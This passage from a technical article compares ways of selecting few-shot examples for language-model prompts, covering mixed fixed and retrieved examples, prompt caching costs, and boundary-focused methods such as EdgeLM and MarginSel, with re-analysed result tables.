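| Navigation | Separates searches for a page or function of the site, such as "customer support", from searches for goods | 730 navigation, 1,554 shopping | Precision 89.1%, recall 92.1% |
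| Order | Detects searches about a past order | 1,000 order, 1,000 other | Precision 99.2%, recall 97.3% |
| Deal | Detects searches for special offers | 492 deal, 1,965 other | Precision 97.2%, recall 100% |
| Question to query | Turns "how to clean a cast iron skillet" into "cast iron skillet cleaning" | 1,543 | ROUGE (overlap with a reference text) 0.81 |

Half of the labelled searches for each task served as the pool and the other half as the test set. K-means selected the global examples from the pool, and RapidFuzz, a program that compares texts character by character, selected the local ones. The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which is small and old by current standards. For each task, the mixed prompt had the same number of examples as the production prompt (11 for Navigation).

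The clearest gain over the production prompts was on Navigation, where precision rose from 82.0% to 89.1% and accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%. The paper suggests that "navigation" is hard to define in words, so examples convey it better than instructions. The paper describes the results on the other three tasks as slightly better than production.

For Navigation, the researchers also kept the total at 11 examples and tried all twelve ways of dividing them. The table gives the reported precision and recall as percentages, along with accuracy recalculated from the recalls.

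| Global | Local | Precision, navigation | Recall, navigation | Recall, shopping | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 90.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 80.7 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 91.3 |
| 7 | 4 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| 6 | 5 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 90.1 | 92.1 | 95.1 | unclear |
| 4 | 7 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 96.1 | 92.4 |
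| 3 | 8 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 81.1 | 88.4 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| 0 | 11 | 78.8 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 |

### Checking the best row

The paper gives recall to four decimal places, which is enough to work out how many searches the model got right. In eleven of the twelve rows, the recalls fit a test set of 311 navigation and 689 shopping searches, up to rounding. With 6 global and 5 local examples, for instance, the model correctly classified 277 navigation and 653 shopping searches, or 930 out of 1,000. (An equal division of the 2,284 labelled searches would have left 1,142 for testing, so the description of the data is also slightly off.)

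The row with 5 global and 6 local examples has the highest recall on navigation searches, 0.9205, but no whole number of correct answers out of 311 gives that figure. Its recalls would fit 302 navigation and 698 shopping searches, with 278 and 664 classified correctly. That would make its accuracy 94.2%, but the paper elsewhere gives 93.2% for what should be the same prompt. Its precision on navigation searches is 90.1% in the split table and 89.1% in the comparison with the production prompt, and only 89.1% fits these counts. The row may come from a different test set, in which case it can't be compared directly with the other eleven.

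There are smaller errors too. In the row with 10 global examples, the precision for shopping searches is inconsistent with the recalls, and in the row with 2, both precisions are. These errors don't affect the recalculated accuracies, which use only recall.

With 1,000 test searches, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.8 to 1.0 points. The split of 6 global and 5 local examples beat all-local by 3.7 points, about 2.9 times the standard error of that difference, and all-global by 2.4 points, about twice the standard error. The true uncertainty in these differences may be somewhat smaller because every split was apparently tested on the same searches, but calculating it would require the individual answers.

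Mixed prompts therefore still have a modest advantage when the doubtful row is excluded. The splits with 5, 7 and 8 local examples scored 92.4 to 93.0%, and the other eight scored 89.3 to 91.3%. These results don't support choosing 6 local examples over 5 or 8.

Even this pattern comes from one model and one task. The researchers also chose the split using test searches rather than separate data. They compared twelve splits and used the highest-scoring one in the comparison with the production prompt. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of the twelve usually somewhat overstates how well that split performs.

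Chance also affects which global examples are chosen. K-means with six clusters produces different centroids from k-means with seven, so each row can have an entirely different set of global examples. Part of the two-point jump between 4 and 5 local examples could come from global examples that happened to work better. Recall on navigation searches moves up and down several times as local examples replace global ones, although the paper describes precision and recall as rising and then falling.

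With 11 global examples, the model found 257 of the 311 navigation searches and wrongly flagged 40 shopping searches as navigation. With 11 local examples, it found 279 but wrongly flagged 75. String matching may have caused some of these false alarms, since "phone support stand" is worded much like "phone support". With 6 global and 5 local examples, the model found 277, almost as many as with 11 local examples, but wrongly flagged only 36.

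On Navigation, the all-global prompt scored 90.6%, below the production prompt's 91.0%, despite the paper's claim that replacing hand-picked examples with automatically chosen global ones "almost always improves performance". Any gain over production on this task therefore seems to have come from adding local examples.

### Replacing the instructions with examples

Production prompts often contain a long definition of the task, rules for formatting the answer and safety instructions. *Examples as the Prompt* also tests a shortened version that replaces all of this with the line "Here are some examples of expected input and output:". The table shows some of the results on Navigation.

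| Instructions | Global + local examples | Accuracy | Searches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 11 hand-picked | 91.0 | 23.2 |
| Production | 5 + 6 | 93.2 | 23.2 |
| One line | 1 + 2 | 81.9 | 48.1 |
| One line | 3 + 4 | 91.1 | 44.1 |
| One line | 5 + 6 | 93.2 | 40.1 |
| One line | 8 + 9 | 94.8 | 35.7 |
| One line | 13 + 14 | 95.7 | 29.9 |
| One line | 19 + 20 | 94.4 | 25.3 |

With 11 examples, the shortened prompt was 2.2 points more accurate than the production prompt. Assuming 1,000 test searches again, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The results with longer prompts are more convincing, because all twelve versions with 17 to 39 examples scored at least 94.1% and averaged 94.7%.

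In a separate measurement, the shortened prompt allowed 72% more searches per second than the production prompt on Navigation and 63% more on Order and Deal. Dropping the long instructions saved about 18 milliseconds per search, and each extra example added about half a millisecond, so adding roughly 35 more examples would use up the time saved.

A one-line instruction works here because the examples can show everything the model needs, which is two labels and what they mean. If no example illustrates a rule, such as what to do with an abusive search, the instructions have to state it, so a customer-facing assistant would need to keep its safety instructions.

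Amazon used the shortened prompts to label more data, then used the enlarged dataset to train a model that recognises brand names. In an online test, the new model raised a combined measure of revenue by 0.06%. This is some evidence that the labels were useful, but the test didn't compare ways of choosing examples, so it doesn't show whether mixing global and local examples helped.

The speed advantage also depends on whether the system stores the computation for the long instructions and reuses it for every search. If it does, the instructions take much less time to process, so removing them saves less. Reusing stored computation also changes the relative processing time of global and local examples.

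### Why the fixed examples go first

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. In the usual design, these lists depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 9,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical in both.

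Prefix caching stores these lists after the first prompt and reuses them for later ones. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, because changing one token can change the keys and values of every token after it. A new timestamp on the first line therefore prevents reuse for the rest of the prompt. OpenAI advises developers to put stable material first and changing material at the end.

For a prompt with both kinds of example, the order that allows caching is instructions, global examples, local examples and test input. Here is a mixed prompt for the online shop:

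```
Sort this shop search into product, browse or help.
lego 10307 eiffel tower -> product
wooden train sets -> browse
parcel arrived damaged -> help
gift card not working -> help
£50 gift card -> product
gift card balance ->
```

The first four lines are the same for every search. The next two are the nearest neighbours of "gift card balance", and the model has to process them afresh along with the search itself. If the two gift-card examples came directly after the instruction, the system could reuse only the first line. (A real prompt would need to be much longer than this before most services would cache it.)

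Retrieving every example separately for each input loses nearly all of this benefit. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite this as a reason to look for a better fixed set. Their method could choose the fixed part of a mixed prompt, but neither of the two studies of mixed prompts tried this.

### Twenty similar examples after a cached block

*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, by researchers at Google and the University of Arizona, tests mixed prompts of 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples. Every mixed prompt ends with the 20 pool members most similar to the test input by cosine similarity. The other 30 to 180 examples form a fixed block. In one version of the method, the block is random. The other version builds it with k-means:

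1. Turn the test inputs into embeddings, without using their answers.
2. Run k-means with 1 to 20 clusters, and choose the number beyond which more clusters bring little improvement.
3. Find the pool members most similar to each centroid.
4. Take an equal number for each centroid, so a block of 180 with three clusters would have 60 from each.

The researchers compared these with four other prompts of the same length, whose examples were chosen at random, by k-means on the pool, by k-means on the test inputs, or by nearest neighbours only. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four datasets, with up to 1,000 test inputs each. The tasks were judging whether one statement follows from another (ANLI), sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they need (TREC), solving altered school mathematics problems (GSM Plus), and picking the right software tool for a request (MetaTool).

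Of the four comparison prompts, random examples scored lowest overall. K-means on the pool scored slightly higher, k-means on the test inputs scored higher still, and nearest neighbours generally scored highest. The two mixed versions matched nearest neighbours on the datasets where it was the best of the four, and beat it on ANLI and MetaTool. Neither mixed version was consistently better than the other.

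On TREC, with 50 examples in the prompt, replacing part of the k-means set with 20 local examples improved performance by more than 11% with Gemini Flash and more than 6% with Gemini Pro, enough to match 50 nearest neighbours. On MetaTool, nearest neighbours alone were barely better than no examples. Random examples helped, and adding 20 local ones to them helped further.

These tests always used 20 similar examples, so we can't tell whether 10 or 40 would have been better. They also didn't try the 20 similar examples alone, so we can't tell how much the fixed block adds. That comparison would be useful because the first 20 neighbours may provide most of the benefit of retrieval, since the advantage of similar examples over random ones fades as prompts get longer.

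Some of the gain from similar examples may come from near-duplicates in the pool. In one GSM Plus prompt printed in the paper, the test question is how many years ago the son of a man named Raymond was born. The two examples just before it are reworded versions of the same problem, and the first has the same answer, 14. GSM Plus consists of variations on a smaller set of problems, and the researchers split datasets of this kind at random, so versions of one problem can end up in both the pool and the test set. Near-duplicates affect nearest-neighbour and mixed prompts alike, so they undermine the comparison between those two less than the comparison of either with random examples.

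### Counting the computation

The costs in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* are estimates from formulas rather than measured times or prices. They count only attention, the part of the computation in which each token uses the keys and values of other tokens. Let n be the number of tokens in a prompt without caching. For a prompt with caching, let c be the number of cached tokens, s the number in the similar examples and t the number in the test input. The costs then grow in proportion to these expressions:

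- Everything retrieved afresh: O(n²), because every token is compared with every other.
- Everything fixed except the test input: O(ct + t²), because only the t new tokens need processing. They are compared with the c cached tokens and with each other.
- Mixed: O(c(s + t) + (s + t)²), because the similar examples are also new.

This estimate assumes 50 tokens for each example and for the test input, and leaves out the instructions. A prompt with 200 retrieved examples then has 10,050 tokens, so n² is about 101 million. A mixed prompt with 180 fixed and 20 similar examples has c = 9,000, s = 1,000 and t = 50. Its computation is 9,000 × 1,050 + 1,050², or about 10.6 million, which is lower by a factor of 9.6. With 50 examples, 30 of them fixed, the reduction is a factor of 2.4. The paper reports reductions by a factor of nearly two for 50 examples and ten for 200.

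The formulas overstate the saving in attention when a model attends only to earlier tokens. A prompt without caching then needs about n²/2 comparisons instead of n². The new part of the mixed prompt needs (s + t)²/2, but its c(s + t) comparisons with the cached block remain, so the saving with 200 examples is about fivefold. However, a model also does a lot of computation on each new token that doesn't depend on prompt length, and in a big model at these lengths, this usually exceeds the computation for attention. The number of new tokens falls from 10,050 to 1,050, again a factor of 9.6, so an overall saving close to tenfold is plausible for processing the prompt. Caching the prompt doesn't remove the further computation needed to write the answer.

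The paper also describes mixed prompts as needing a similar amount of computation to fully fixed ones, which is true only in comparison with retrieving every example. With 200 fixed examples, only the 50 tokens of the test input are new, and the attention formula gives 0.5 million. The mixed prompt needs 21 times as much computation by this measure.

### What users pay

Prices narrow these gaps because services still charge for cached tokens. For its models from GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prefix for at least 30 minutes. On most of these models, each reuse of the prefix costs a tenth of the normal price. Google Cloud's *context cache overview* lists a 90% discount on cached tokens for Gemini 2.5 and later models, plus a storage charge if the developer creates the cache explicitly.

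The table applies a read price of one tenth to the same example. It leaves out the one-off cost of storing the block and the cost of the answer.

| Prompt | New tokens | Cached tokens | Price, in normally priced tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 similar examples | 10,050 | 0 | 10,050 |
| 180 fixed and 20 similar | 1,050 | 9,000 | 1,950 |
| 200 fixed | 50 | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| 20 similar | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |

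The mixed prompt costs about a fifth as much as a prompt with 200 similar examples, not a tenth. Storing its fixed block has a one-time cost equivalent to 11,250 tokens, and the savings cover this by the second request.

The last two rows cost the same because one local example costs as much as ten cached global ones. A team that pays by the token can therefore choose between 20 local examples and a mix of 10 local and 100 cached global ones for the same price. Both *Examples as the Prompt* and the Gemini experiments compare prompts with equal numbers of examples, so neither shows which combination gives the best accuracy for a given price.

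Measured savings from caching vary by service. Anthropic reported, at the time of Claude 3.5, that caching a fixed many-shot prompt of 10,000 tokens cut the cost by 86% and the wait for the first token from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answered research questions through repeated web searches, with fixed instructions of 10,000 tokens. With the best caching method for each of four models, costs fell by 41 to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6 to 31%. Agents send a growing history with each request, so these figures are only a rough guide to classification prompts.

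Lumer and colleagues also found that caching too much can slow a system down. With GPT-4o, caching only the fixed instructions cut the wait by 30.9%, but caching the whole prompt, including search results that would soon change, increased it by 8.8%. This is probably because the system spent time storing material it never reused. In a mixed prompt, the cached part should therefore end just before the local examples. On OpenAI's newer models, developers can mark that point themselves, which also avoids paying the higher storage price for local examples.

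Caching does not reduce the cost of very short prompts. OpenAI's newer models only cache prefixes of at least 1,024 tokens, and Google lists minimums of 2,048 for Gemini 2.5 models and 4,096 for several later ones. Eleven short searches and their labels might take 100 to 200 tokens. Without long instructions before them, they would not be cached, and a local example would cost the same as a global one.

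It can then be cheaper to make the prompt longer. Let L be the length of a fixed block below the minimum M, N the number of requests, w the storage price and r the reuse price, both as multiples of the normal price. Without caching, the block costs N × L. Extended to M tokens and cached, it costs M × (w + (N − 1)r). OpenAI gives the resulting rule, which is to extend the block when

L > M × (r + (w − r)/N).

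With M = 1,024, w = 1.25, r = 0.1 and ten requests, the threshold is 220 tokens. Without more examples, a fixed block of 300 tokens would cost 3,000 over the ten requests. Adding global examples until the block reached 1,024 tokens would reduce the cost to 2,202. The lower figure assumes that the block is still stored at every later request, which is less likely on a site with little traffic. The shop should also check that the extra examples don't reduce accuracy.

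### When the pool is small

*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* tests whether selection still helps when the whole pool fits in the prompt. It uses three tasks: naming the shape that a set of drawing commands produces, working out the order of seven objects from clues, and identifying the type of error in a translation. Each task had a pool of 100 examples and 150 test inputs, and every prompt held 100 examples. The comparison prompt contained the whole pool, while the mixed prompts had 20, 40, 60 or 80 similar examples and filled the remaining places with examples chosen at random or by k-means.

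The researchers chose the two parts independently, so some examples appeared twice and others not at all. With 20 similar examples and 80 distinct examples chosen at random, about 16 would be repeated on average and 16 left out. The mixed prompts still did better than using the whole pool, and adjusting the share of similar examples gave gains of about 3 to 6%. The paper concludes that repeating an example can help when it is relevant to the test input.

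These gains are weak evidence. With 150 test inputs, a single accuracy score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, and the best share of similar examples was chosen on the same test inputs used to measure the gain. Near-duplicates may have helped here too. In a printed prompt for the ordering task, the two similar examples repeat the test input's puzzle about seven birds, clues included, but ask about different positions in the row, so their answers rule out two of the seven options.

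The mixed prompts also differ in order, since they put the most similar examples at the end. Testing whether repetition itself helps would require comparing the mixed prompts with prompts that contain the whole pool sorted by similarity to the test input.

### Placing centroids from real inputs

The k-means version of the method uses the test inputs to choose the fixed block. This gives it information that random selection and k-means on the pool don't have, though it doesn't reveal any answers. In an experiment, all the test inputs are available at the start, but a system in use has only past inputs, such as the shop's searches from last week, which may not resemble future ones. The paper suggests updating the selection as inputs arrive, but each update changes the fixed block, which must then be stored again at additional cost.

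For a first version, a random block is the simpler choice, since it did about as well as the k-means block in mixed prompts and needs no test inputs. A team with logs of real inputs can also try the k-means block and keep it only if it does better.

### Tuning the split

There is no general best ratio in these results. The better splits for Amazon's searches had 5 to 8 local examples out of 11, while the Gemini prompts had 20 out of 50 to 200. A team can find a suitable split for its own task as follows:

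1. Divide the labelled data into a pool, a tuning set and a final test set. Put near-duplicates in the same part, unless users really will send repeats of inputs that are already in the pool.
2. Set a limit on price or response time, and list a few prompts within it. These should include all global, all local and two or three mixtures. If caching applies, the prompts can have different numbers of examples.
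3. Build the global set from the pool alone. Repeat this with several random draws or k-means starting points, so that one lucky set doesn't decide the result.
4. For each tuning input, retrieve local examples from the pool, skipping any that are already in the global set.
5. Run every prompt on the same tuning inputs and compare the answers input by input.
6. Choose the cheapest prompt that is not clearly worse than the best one. Run it once on the final test set, together with the current prompt.

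Step 5 makes better use of the data than comparing two overall accuracies. Let b be the number of inputs that only prompt A gets right, and c the number that only prompt B gets right. With N inputs, A's lead is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/N. Suppose A is a mixed prompt and B is an all-global prompt, with N = 1,000, b = 50 and c = 26. A's lead is then 2.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9. The standard error would be about 1.2 if we treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of inputs, as in the check on Amazon's table.

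Detecting small differences between splits takes a lot of data. If two prompts differ in correctness on 8% of inputs, a one-point lead in accuracy is twice its standard error only with about 3,200 tuning inputs. With a few hundred, it makes sense to compare only three splits (all global, all local and an even mixture), because that is too few inputs to distinguish 5 local examples from 6.

When labelled data are scarce, a team can set aside the final test set and divide the rest into five parts. Each part serves once as the tuning set while the other four form the pool, so the team uses every labelled input outside the test set to choose the split between global and local examples. The team can then put all five parts into the pool and evaluate the chosen split on the test set, using the same pool that the system will use.

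## Corner cases and class boundaries

A corner case is an input that is unusual for its class or close to another class. *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (Peeters, Steiner and Bizer, 2023) uses the term for pairs of records that look as if they belong to the wrong class. Entity matching is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, two shops may describe the same product in very different words, or two different products may have almost the same name.

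A fixed representative set tends to leave out corner cases. Both k-means and coverage objectives favour examples that resemble many others in the pool, and a corner case usually doesn't. Even a set built to include corner cases could hold only a few of the many kinds in a large pool.

Nearest-neighbour retrieval finds examples similar to the input, but they may all have the same label. If the model already tends to predict that label, the prompt only reinforces the tendency. A label shared by all the neighbours is usually correct, as it was in Mishra and colleagues' experiments, but corner cases are likely to be among the exceptions.

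### Two records that differ in one field

Peeters and colleagues give an example prompt for deciding whether "DYMO D1 – Roll (1.9cm x 7m)" and "DYMO D1 Tape 12mm x 7m" match. Both are label-printer tapes of the same make, type and length, but the first is 19 mm wide and the second 12 mm, so they are different products. The difference is easy to miss because one width is in centimetres and the other in millimetres.

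Suppose the pool contains the pairs below. The first and fourth come from the same printed prompt. The other pairs and all the similarities are invented.

| Pair | Label | Similarity to the test pair |
|---|---|---|
| DYMO D1 19 mm x 7 m / Dymo D1 (19mm x 7m – BoW) | match | 0.92 |
| DYMO D1 Tape 12mm x 7m / Dymo D1 roll 12 mm, 7 m | match | 0.91 |
| DYMO D1 9mm x 7m / Dymo D1 Tape (0.9cm x 7m) | match | 0.89 |
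| DYMO D1 Tape 24mm / Dymo D1 19mm x 7m | non-match | 0.84 |
| Brother TZe tape 12mm / Brother TZe tape 18mm | non-match | 0.71 |
| DYMO D1 Tape 12mm x 7m / Dymo LabelWriter printer | non-match | 0.55 |

A fixed set would probably show the most common kind of non-match, such as the tape and the printer. These two products share almost nothing except the brand, so the pair doesn't show whether width matters. The three nearest neighbours are all matches whose records differ only in wording or units, which suggests that small differences don't matter. The fourth pair is more useful because it shows that a different width makes a different product.

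### How EdgeLM selects examples

Omidvartehrani, Daviran and colleagues (2026), in *EDGELM*, describe a method that looks for pairs like the fourth. It fills some places in the prompt with "data-edge" examples, which are neighbours with different labels. The other places go to "model-edge" examples, which are neighbours that the model answered wrongly when it had no examples. The method works like this:

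1. Before any test input arrives, run the model on every pool example with no examples in the prompt. Store the ones it gets wrong, along with its wrong answers.
2. For a test input, rank the pool by similarity and take the top w members as the neighbourhood.
3. Look at the nearest members, as many as there are places for data-edge examples. If they already show as many of the neighbourhood's labels as the places allow, keep them.
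4. Otherwise, group the neighbourhood by label. Take the most similar remaining example from each group in turn until the places are full.
5. From the stored errors, take those most similar to the test input, skipping any example already chosen.
6. Write the data-edge examples first, in the usual form. Then write each model-edge example with the model's wrong answer, marked as wrong, followed by the right one.

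If the whole neighbourhood has one label, step 4 simply returns the nearest neighbours. For the tapes, suppose there are two places for data-edge examples and one for a model-edge example, and that the model had wrongly matched the two Brother tapes. The prompt would then look like this:

```
Do the two records describe the same product?
DYMO D1 19 mm x 7 m | Dymo D1 (19mm x 7m - BoW) -> match
DYMO D1 Tape 24mm | Dymo D1 19mm x 7m -> non-match
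Brother TZe tape 12mm | Brother TZe tape 18mm
  tempting but wrong: match
  correct: non-match
DYMO D1 - Roll (1.9cm x 7m) | DYMO D1 Tape 12mm x 7m ->
```

Omidvartehrani and colleagues tested EdgeLM on five tasks with three datasets each. The tasks were finding errors in table cells, matching records, matching columns from different tables, filling in missing values, and picking out network attacks among connection records. Each dataset had at most 2,500 cases, with 80% in the pool and 20% in the test set. Every few-shot prompt held five examples. The first table shows F1 multiplied by 100 and averaged over the tasks. "Balanced" examples cover the labels evenly but are chosen without regard to the test input.

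| Model | No examples | Random | Balanced | Nearest neighbours | EdgeLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 62.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 52.8 | 54.7 | 66.8 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 49.2 | 56.2 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.2 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 76.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 69.7 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 87.0 | 89.6 |

The second table shows EdgeLM's lead over nearest neighbours on each task, in points.

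| Task | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell errors | 10.9 | 10.7 | 12.7 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Matching records | 3.4 | 6.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 | 2.8 |
| Matching columns | 0.8 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Missing values | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Network attacks | 21.2 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

EdgeLM had the highest F1 in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and task. Its lead was smaller where nearest-neighbour selection already did well. On network attacks, for instance, Gemini scored 98.3 with nearest-neighbour selection, which left little room for improvement.

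Accuracy alone would not have shown some of these differences. On cell errors, Mistral's accuracy was highest with no examples, at 85.7%, but its F1 was only 23.6 because it handled the errors themselves badly. With EdgeLM, its accuracy fell to 81.8% and its F1 rose to 47.1.

For Llama, balanced examples did better than EdgeLM on two datasets. One consists of hospital records in which only about 2.5% of the cells contain an error, such as "birminghxm", so almost all of a cell's nearest neighbours are clean. F1 was 22.1 with balanced examples, 16.4 with EdgeLM and 13.2 with nearest neighbours. In the other dataset, the task is to decide whether two publication records match. Llama scored 85.5 with no examples, 89.4 with balanced ones and 82.4 with EdgeLM. Its answers were mostly right without examples, and EdgeLM's difficult examples seem to have made them worse.

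### Where the gain comes from

The ablation tests each part on its own by comparing five data-edge or five model-edge examples with five random ones. Both kinds did better than random on every task. But nearest neighbours are a fairer comparison for the data-edge examples, and that comparison is possible with the Llama results. The table averages each task's scores over its three datasets.

| Five examples | Cell errors | Records | Columns | Missing values | Attacks | Average |
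|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 46.3 | 80.0 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.4 | 55.8 | 91.0 | 58.6 | 81.0 | 66.8 |
| 5 data-edge | 46.6 | 55.8 | 91.0 | 58.5 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| 5 model-edge | 54.3 | 57.2 | 85.6 | 53.1 | 85.1 | 67.1 |
| 2 data-edge, 3 model-edge | 58.2 | 62.6 | 94.2 | 60.3 | 98.0 | 74.7 |

Five data-edge examples did no better than the five nearest neighbours. On ten of the fifteen datasets, the two scores are identical to three decimal places. The method probably rarely changed the selection, because either the nearest five already had different labels or the neighbourhood had only one label. The mixed prompts have two places for these examples instead of five, so the nearest examples will share a label more often and the contrast rule may matter more.

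The gain over nearest neighbours therefore comes from adding the model's errors, at least for Llama. Testing two plain neighbours with three errors would show what the contrast rule adds, and testing errors with only the right answer would show whether including the wrong answer helps. There is some reason to doubt that it does. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how often models solved questions and reports that putting a wrong demonstration beside a correct one consistently did worse than using correct demonstrations alone, and sometimes worse than using none.

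The exact split matters less than including both kinds of example. Choosing the best split for each dataset beat always using two data-edge and three model-edge examples by only 1.0 point on average. Omidvartehrani and colleagues call the two-and-three split a fixed default, although their main scores for Llama match those from other splits on several datasets. Using the default throughout would have raised Llama's average from 74.3 to 74.7, so varying the split did not inflate the result. The method's lead over nearest neighbours stayed between 6.6 and 7.7 points for prompts of 3 to 10 examples and neighbourhoods of 5 to 100.

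This step requires an extra run of the model for each pool example, up to 2,000 for each dataset here. A new model makes different errors, so changing the model means repeating it.

### Labels that the model confuses

The idea of choosing examples by the model's own errors is older. Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, first find the two labels that the model considers most likely for the test input. They then search the nearest neighbours for examples that meet up to three conditions:

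1. The correct label is one of those two.
2. The model answered the example wrongly without examples.
3. The model's wrong answer was also one of the two.

For the comment "Ok! I like making friends", the top two labels were *love* and *joy*. The four nearest neighbours were all about friends, but only one had either label, and the model wrongly answered *joy*. When given four examples of *love* and *joy* instead, it correctly answered *love*.

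Gao and colleagues tested two sizes of Flan-PaLM 2, a Google model, on sexist posts, film reviews with five grades, and comments with 28 emotion labels. The table shows average F1 with four examples.

| Selection | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 46.8 | 52.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 45.6 | 54.6 |
| Condition 1 | 47.2 | 55.6 |
| Conditions 1 and 2 | 48.2 | 55.6 |
| All three | 49.8 | 56.2 |

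The gains over nearest neighbours were 1.5, 2.2 and 2.6 points, averaged over both models and both prompt sizes (four and eight examples). With all three conditions, the gain was 3.9 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one.

Some of this gain probably comes from showing the model more examples with the test input's correct label. On average, 44.2% of the chosen examples had that label, compared with 30.9% of the nearest neighbours. But this can't explain all of the gain. For the smaller model with four examples, adding the second and third conditions raised F1 on all three datasets, even though it lowered this percentage and made the examples less similar to the input. On the sexist posts, finding four examples required searching 16 neighbours with the first condition alone and more than 250 with all three.

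### The support-vector argument

*MarginSel* (Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to list every label that might apply to an input, once for each pool example and once for each test input. It then draws examples whose list exactly matches the test input's, for instance "overgeneralization, mind reading". It is more likely to draw examples with rarer labels, and it can add some nearest neighbours.

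Ambati and colleagues justify this by comparison with a support vector machine. That classifier draws the boundary between two classes with the widest possible margin, and only the training examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine its position. They use a simplified form of attention in which the examples change the matrix that the model applies to the test input by

ΔW = Σ over k of β(k) · y(k) x(k)ᵀ.

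Here x(k) and y(k) are the vectors for the input and label of example k. In a support vector machine, the weight β(k) is zero for every example away from the boundary. If the same were true of a language model, easy examples would be useless.

But their derivation for attention gives every example a weight of one. The zero weights come from the optimisation problem that a support vector machine solves, and the derivation doesn't show that a language model solves it too. The argument is therefore an analogy, and the case for MarginSel depends on the experiments. This table shows F1 averaged over four models and prompts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 examples.

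| Selection | Distorted thinking in patients' messages | Medical abstracts | Film reviews, five grades | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 58.3 | 51.2 | 45.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 32.4 | 61.7 | 54.3 | 49.5 |
| MarginSel, hard examples only | 31.2 | 60.8 | 53.5 | 48.5 |
| MarginSel with some neighbours | 32.8 | 63.0 | 53.6 | 49.8 |

Ambati and colleagues report gains of 2 to 7 points over random examples. The mixed version beat nearest neighbours by only 0.3 points on average, and hard examples alone scored 1.0 point below nearest neighbours. The film-review column is uncertain because the nearest-neighbour scores for two models are identical at all five prompt sizes. The mixture's proportions are unclear for two of the models because one table gives the share of hard examples as both 90% and 10%.

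MarginSel's largest gain over nearest neighbours came on the medical abstracts, which had the least ambiguous labels. Mistral-7B listed only one possible label for 82.2% of them. For those abstracts, MarginSel selects examples that the model also gave a single label, which are not really boundary examples. On the patients' messages, where 96.4% had more than one possible label, the gain was 0.4 points.

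### Are boundary examples enough?

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, measure how confidently the model gets an example wrong. The misconfidence of an example (x, y) is

ψ = (highest probability of any wrong label) / (probability of y).

An example scores 3.5 if the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.70 and the right label 0.20 (0.70/0.20). A borderline example with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.50 scores 0.96 (0.48/0.50). The method builds a global set by starting with 16 random examples, using them as the prompt to score a pool of 500, and replacing eight of the 16 with the highest-scoring examples from the pool.

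With GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct on 13 tasks in five groups, average F1 was 67.4 with random examples, 69.9 with nearest neighbours, 71.3 with ambiguity-aware selection and 75.4 with misconfidence-based selection. Xu and Zhang write that ambiguity-aware selection did worse than nearest neighbours on all tasks, but their table puts it ahead in four of the five groups. Some test sets had about 100 cases or fewer.

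Replacing all 16 examples instead of eight reduced the average to about 68.5, little better than random. Xu and Zhang attribute the drop to lost information about how common each label is. The group of tasks with balanced labels lost only 1.7 points, which fits that explanation. On the two datasets where they compared prompts by level of misconfidence, examples the model confidently got right also helped more than borderline ones.

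The other experiments also indicate that hard examples need ordinary ones beside them. Five model-edge examples scored lower than the mixture of two and three on 14 of EdgeLM's 15 datasets. In MarginSel's tests, hard examples alone did worse than nearest neighbours. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* compared uncertain, varied, similar and random examples on 15 models and 24 tasks. Similar examples did best. Uncertain ones did poorly, although they work well for training classifiers.

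This makes sense if a model infers the rule partly from what is common in the prompt. If every *browse* example in the shop's prompt looked like a *product* search, the model might label ordinary product searches *browse*.

Examples that a person picks to help with corner cases don't necessarily do better than random ones. For entity matching, Peeters and colleagues had a data engineer pick a fixed set of examples that were varied and potentially helpful for corner cases. They compared this set with random examples and with the most similar matches and non-matches in equal numbers. With ten examples, GPT-4o's average F1 over six datasets was 89.5 with the hand-picked set, 89.9 with random examples and 91.2 with the similar ones.

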